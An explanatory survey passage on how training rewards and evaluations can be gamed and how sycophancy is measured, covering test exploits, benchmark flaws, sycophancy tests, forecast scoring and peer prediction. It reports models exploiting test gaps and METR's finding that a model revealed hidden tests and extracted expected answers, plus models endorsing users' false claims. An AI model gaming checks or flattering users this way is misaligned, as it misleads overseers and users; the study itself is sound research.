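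A pass is a practical success, and like other practical successes it doesn't guarantee truth. A model may reach the right number by bad reasoning, or prove a theorem in Lean that someone mistranslated from ordinary language. A correct answer and a trick that passes the same check also both score 1, so the reward doesn't favor the correct answer. Suppose that on a hard programming task, the starting model solves the problem 0.1% of the time, exploits a gap in the tests 1% of the time and otherwise fails. With the test result as the reward, the exact solution to the RLHF objective at $\beta = 5$ is a model that exploits the gap 57% of the time and solves the problem 6% of the time. On an easy task where real solutions outnumber tricks before training, they would still outnumber them afterwards.

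Tests can also fail correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems based on real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the issue description and the old code, and must write a fix without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, but those 82 alone make up 16% of it.

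In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific details of the original fix. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so an equivalent fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. Such tests reward agreement with whoever wrote the original fix, which is a kind of conformism even though no evaluator is involved.

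Remembering a benchmark's problems helps a model pass its tests. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for some problems. In one case, GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that a later release of the software had added a parameter called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the description didn't mention. OpenAI recommended using a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. Pass rates on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI later audited it for flaws too.

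When a model exploits a test, its measured ability depends on how the evaluators score the exploit. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model included code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

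| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but someone first has to detect the cheating and decide that it broke the rules, so the score still depends on human judgement. A developer who trained a model on the same tasks without catching the exploits would be rewarding the model for cheating.

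### Verifiable rewards and sycophancy in conversation

The answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on who is asking, so training on such problems might make a model less eager to please. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, just before and after their training on verifiable rewards. They measured how often the models gave up correct answers under pressure, sided with a user's stated opinions, and showed social sycophancy.

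| Test | OLMo 3, before and after | Tülu 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers (SycEval) | 63.8%, 67.9% | 45.1%, 45.7% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 81.8%, 93.5% | 92.0%, 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 87.9%, 86.8% | 73.7%, 74.0% |

Five of the six rates rose, though most of the changes were small. Blank and colleagues had also found that this stage made little difference to how often OLMo 3 gave in to challenges. One training run for each of two small models can't show that verifiable rewards cause sycophancy, but these results don't support the hope that they cure it.

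The training problems may partly explain this. If nearly all of them have solutions, a model gains little by learning to object to the question, and if none includes a mistaken user, it gets no practice in correcting one.

Models trained this way often reason at length before replying, and this reasoning can make them more or less sycophantic. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) traces how a model's tendency to side with the user changes as it reasons.

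Step-by-step reasoning mostly reduced sycophancy, more so on factual questions than on matters of opinion. But in some cases, reasoning led an initially unbiased model to agree with the user, and in others an initial bias towards the user grew as the reasoning went on.

### The same question with and without the user's view

A paired-prompt test asks one question twice and changes only something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the user's opinion. The score is the difference between the two results:

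$$D = P(\text{endorse} \mid \text{view stated}) - P(\text{endorse} \mid \text{no view stated}).$$

If a model recommends antibiotics for a cold 5% of the time when the user is neutral and 35% of the time when the user believes they work, the difference $D$ is 30 percentage points. The developer can calculate $D$ without asking anyone to rate the replies or knowing whether antibiotics work for colds.

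Other versions put the user's view after the answer. Sharma and colleagues' published tests, now known as SycophancyEval, include the "are you sure?" challenge, which *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) applies to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. SycEval uses maths and medical questions and four levels of rebuttal. According to *FIGS* (2026), the first is a plain contradiction, and the later levels add a claim of expertise, then a justification and finally an invented citation. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) builds the challenge from a conflicting answer that a model gave to the same question.

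*PARROT* (2025) puts SycEval's overall sycophancy rate at about 58%, but in most of those cases the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. *FIGS* objects that SycEval uses the same label for justified corrections and for giving in to pressure. SycEval also misses unwarranted praise that accompanies a correct answer. Yang and colleagues counted only changes from right to wrong and found rates of 43% to 68% in the released versions of three small models.

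Suppose three models each answer 60 of 100 medical questions correctly. A user then disputes every answer, proposing the right one when the model was wrong and a wrong one when the model was right.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Answers changed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 0% | 60% |
| Always accepts the user's answer | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 100% | 40% |
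| Weighs the objection | 6 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 36% | 84% |

Rewarding models for rarely changing their answers favors the stubborn model, even though it ends up less accurate than the model that weighs objections. A better score is the share of wrong answers a model corrects minus the share of right answers it abandons. The first two models score 0 on this measure, and the third scores 65 points.

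A low rate of change may also mean only that a model holds its answers firmly. Yao and colleagues point out that this firmness protects wrong answers from correction as well as right ones from bad suggestions. The rate also depends on where the suggestion appears. The tuned models switched from a correct answer to the suggested one on 12–52% of questions when "I think the answer is X" came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply to their answer.

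### Proofs of false theorems

A user can also build a mistake into the question. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, took 504 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and used a model to turn each into a plausible but false statement. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked the results. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version asks for a proof that it is 40, which is wrong. A model counts as sycophantic if it offers a proof of the false statement.

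Among ten models, the rate ranged from 29.0% for GPT-5 to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Developers have since released stronger models. Results on the original problems help separate sycophancy from inability. On questions that called for a full proof, GPT-5 "proved" 47.7% of the false statements when it couldn't solve the original problem, and 21.5% when it could. In the first group, it may have missed the error. That explanation is less convincing for the second group, although solving one version of a problem doesn't guarantee spotting the flaw in another.

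Telling models to check the statement first reduced sycophancy, by 34.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.1. But most of the improvement came from models proving the true theorem without pointing out the user's mistake. Fine-tuning a small model on good responses lowered its sycophancy rate only from 55.6% to 51.0%. Petrov and colleagues also had models choose the best of four of their own answers. The models often chose a false proof when an honest answer was available, so a model judge's approval was a poor substitute for checking the mathematics.

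*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a research-level version called BrokenArXiv, which gives models altered claims from the abstracts of recent papers to prove. A model could get a perfect score on false claims by rejecting every claim, so researchers also have to test it on true ones.

### Training for consistent answers

Paired prompts can also supply training data. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, ask a model a neutral question and record its answer. They then add a sentence in which the user prefers a wrong option, and train the model to give the answer it gave before. Training minimises

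$$-\ln \pi(y_{\text{neutral}} \mid x_{\text{with view}}),$$

which is small when the model is likely to repeat its neutral answer despite the user's view. A second method trains the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt, to match those for the neutral question.

Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models less likely to choose the user's wrong suggestion. The first did so without reducing accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. Training on answers from an older, weaker model generally worked less well. DPO was very effective on the smallest model but the least effective method on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

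Consistency training needs no answer key because its targets are the model's own answers to neutral users, including the mistaken ones. If the model tells neutral users that acid causes most stomach ulcers, the training teaches it to say the same to a user who suspects a bacterium, which would replace sycophancy with conformism.

Some changes of answer are also correct. Suppose a user has a sore throat, and the chance that she has a bacterial infection is 10%. She takes a test that detects 90% of such infections and gives a false positive in 5% of other cases. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those rates:

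$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} = 2.$$

A positive result therefore raises the probability to about 67%, so the advice about antibiotics should change. If she only says she is sure it is bacterial, and people with viral infections say so just as often, the probability stays at 10%. Consistency training is safe only if the developer can tell messages that contain evidence, like the first, from messages that don't.

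Yao and colleagues suggest that a good model would keep a firmly held answer when a user merely objects, give more weight to a credible source than to a discredited one, and yield more readily when it was unsure to begin with. No model they tested had all three properties, though each property appeared in at least one.

### Comparing models with a crowd

Advice about a quarrel with a brother can't be checked against an answer key, so *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares models' replies with replies that people wrote. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to present. A model judge applies the same criteria, such as emotional validation, to both sets of replies.

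In the early version of the study, models offered emotional validation in 76% of advice cases. When readers had condemned a Reddit poster, models sided with the poster 42% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. In a later version of the paper, models protected the user's face 45 points more than people did.

One objection is that this replaces one person's approval with a majority's. The crowd has the advantage of having no pride invested in the user's behaviour. But Reddit readers hear only one side, are self-selected and may influence one another, so their votes are far from the independent votes that Condorcet's theorem requires. They may also be harsher than a good friend, and a reply that comforts someone after a bereavement isn't flattery just because strangers would have been less gentle.

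The objection is strongest if a developer uses the crowd's verdict as a training target, because a model could then earn reward by copying the crowd's prejudices. The comparison can still be useful as a measurement if the crowd makes some mistakes. If readers were wrong about 15 out of 100 authors they condemned, a model with perfect judgement would side with those 15 and appear 15% sycophantic. Crowd mistakes could explain an average of 42% only if readers were wrong about 42 of the 100, which is possible, but the critic would need evidence for it.

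A sycophancy test depends less on crowd opinion when the model judges the same quarrel from both sides. Yang and colleagues describe how ELEPHANT does this with 1,591 posts in which readers had cleared the writer of blame. A model reads each story once from the writer's point of view and once from the other party's, and each time has to say whether the narrator was in the wrong. It counts as sycophantic if it clears both narrators. In the later version of *ELEPHANT*, models did this in 48% of cases.

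A model that always blames the narrator or always sides with the guilty party would pass this test. Sometimes neither party is to blame, and a retelling can omit something important. Results may also depend on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 of these pairs to compare the public chat interface with the programming interface that researchers usually test.

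One test of sycophancy can't substitute for another. Syco-bench separately tests whether models pick the user's side, mirror the user's views, favour work attributed to the user and accept delusions. *PARROT* reports correlations below 0.3 between these parts.

### Scoring forecasts after the event

For some questions, nobody knows the answer yet but everyone will later. A developer can ask a model for the probability that the lunch-box business will make a profit in its first year, and score the forecast when the accounts come in. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability $q$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

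$$\text{Brier score} = (q-o)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose the model's actual probability estimate is 5%. If it states 5%, its expected score is $0.05 \times 0.95^2 + 0.95 \times 0.05^2$, or about 0.05. If it flatters the user by stating 80%, its expected score is about 0.61. The honest estimate has the best expected score, so the model has no incentive to exaggerate. In hindsight feedback, by contrast, a person still rates the advice after seeing the result, and may like it for the wrong reasons.

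The developer learns little from one result, since an event with a 5% chance sometimes happens, so they need many forecasts, and some take years to resolve. A model can also improve its average score by choosing easy questions, or by copying a betting market without adding any information. If only the top forecaster in a contest wins, bold guesses may beat honest ones. A forecast can also prevent its own test, for example if it leads the user to abandon the business.

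Researchers can also use the Brier score to study how users influence a model's confidence. *PARROT* describes a 2024 study in which Sicilia and colleagues measured how users' suggestions changed this score. Going along with the user sometimes made the model's confidence look better matched to its accuracy, so a better score doesn't prove that a model is less sycophantic.

### Peer prediction

When no outcome will ever settle a question, a developer can score an answer by how well it helps to predict what others say. This is peer prediction. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to language models using three roles. One model, the source, gives an answer. Another, the target, answers separately. A third, the expert, predicts the target's answer before and after seeing the source's. A simple version of the score is

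$$\ln P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \ln P(\text{target's answer}).$$

Suppose the target explains that viruses cause colds. If the source's answer raises the expert's probability for that explanation from 50% to 80%, the source scores $\ln(0.8/0.5)$, or 0.47. If a flattering answer lowers it to 40%, the source scores −0.22. The expert never has to decide which answer is true. The paper assumes that experts are honest, though they can be weak and easy to fool, and reports that the method resists deception by stronger models.

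The score rewards information that the source and target share. That information can be real knowledge of the world, but it can also be a shared mistake. If both models wrongly learned that acid causes ulcers, each one's answer will help predict the other's. Models could also coordinate on a habit, such as always praising the user's plan, that makes their answers predictable but uninformative. Peer prediction therefore works best when most participants are honest and learned about the subject in different ways.

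### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed a rule that can overrule a mistaken majority. Ask 100 people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and also ask what percentage of the others will say yes. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is larger and more famous. Suppose 65 people say yes and expect 80% of people to agree with them. The other 35 say no, but many of them know that this is a common mistake, so on average they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is

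$$0.65 \times 80\% + 0.35 \times 70\% = 76.5\%.$$

65% said "yes" and 35% said "no". People had predicted that only 23.5% would say "no", so it is the surprisingly popular answer and the rule selects it.

To see the reasoning behind the rule, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would say yes if it weren't. Someone who isn't sure whether it is the capital will predict a figure between 65% and 90%. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, the actual figure is 65%, so "yes" falls short of the average prediction. If it is, the actual figure is 90%, and "yes" exceeds the prediction.

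The rule works only if some people know the truth and people can roughly predict how others will vote. If nobody has heard of Harrisburg, there is no hidden knowledge for it to find. It can also fail when people underestimate the size of a fringe group. If 3% of people say that the earth is flat and everyone predicts 1%, the rule picks the flat earth because that answer is more popular than predicted. An organised group could produce the same result on purpose by voting for an answer and predicting that almost nobody else will.

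*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts the rule to language models. Instead of asking each model for a prediction, it estimates how likely one model is to give an answer when another has given a particular answer. For each answer $s$, it subtracts the expected number of votes from the actual number:

$$\text{Advantage}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{a_i = s\} - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} P(A_i = s \mid A_j = a_j).$$

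Here $a_i$ is model $i$'s answer, and the first sum counts the votes for $s$. Suppose two models say yes to the Philadelphia question and one says no. On similar questions, when one model says yes, another says yes 90% of the time, and when one says no, another says yes 60% of the time. The expected number of yes votes is 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.90 = 2.4. The actual number is 2, so "yes" has an advantage of −0.4 and "no" has one of 0.4, and the rule picks "no" even though most of the models said yes.

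With three models, one careless answer could have the same effect. Shared training is also a problem, since Kohli's panel of nine models was equivalent to only about two independent judges and may often have included no model with the right answer.

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tries a variant on three models that mark students' work. Three models are too few for the usual comparison of votes and predictions, so the researchers average the models' predicted distributions of marks and choose the mark with the largest share. This selects the mark the models most expect, rather than one that is more common than they expect, so it could reinforce conformism. The paper treats these results as exploratory.

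The table compares the designs.

| Design | What it measures | Where it works | How it can be gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards | Success at passing a check | Code, formal proofs and questions with known answers | Exploit gaps in the tests or memorise the solutions |
| Paired prompts | How much an answer changes with the user's view | Questions where the user's view isn't evidence | Never change an answer, even when the user is right |
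| Consistency training | Agreement with the model's own neutral answer | Subjects where the neutral answer is usually right | Repeat the same mistake to everyone |
| Human baselines | Distance from a crowd's replies or verdicts | Detecting unusually high rates of support for users | Copy the crowd's tone and prejudices |
| Forecast scoring | Accuracy of stated probabilities | Events that resolve clearly and fairly soon | Choose easy questions or copy the market |
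| Peer prediction | Information shared with other participants | Honest participants with different sources of knowledge | Coordinate on a predictable habit |
| Surprisingly popular rule | Support beyond what people predicted | Factual questions where an informed minority knows the common mistake | Vote as a group and predict little support |
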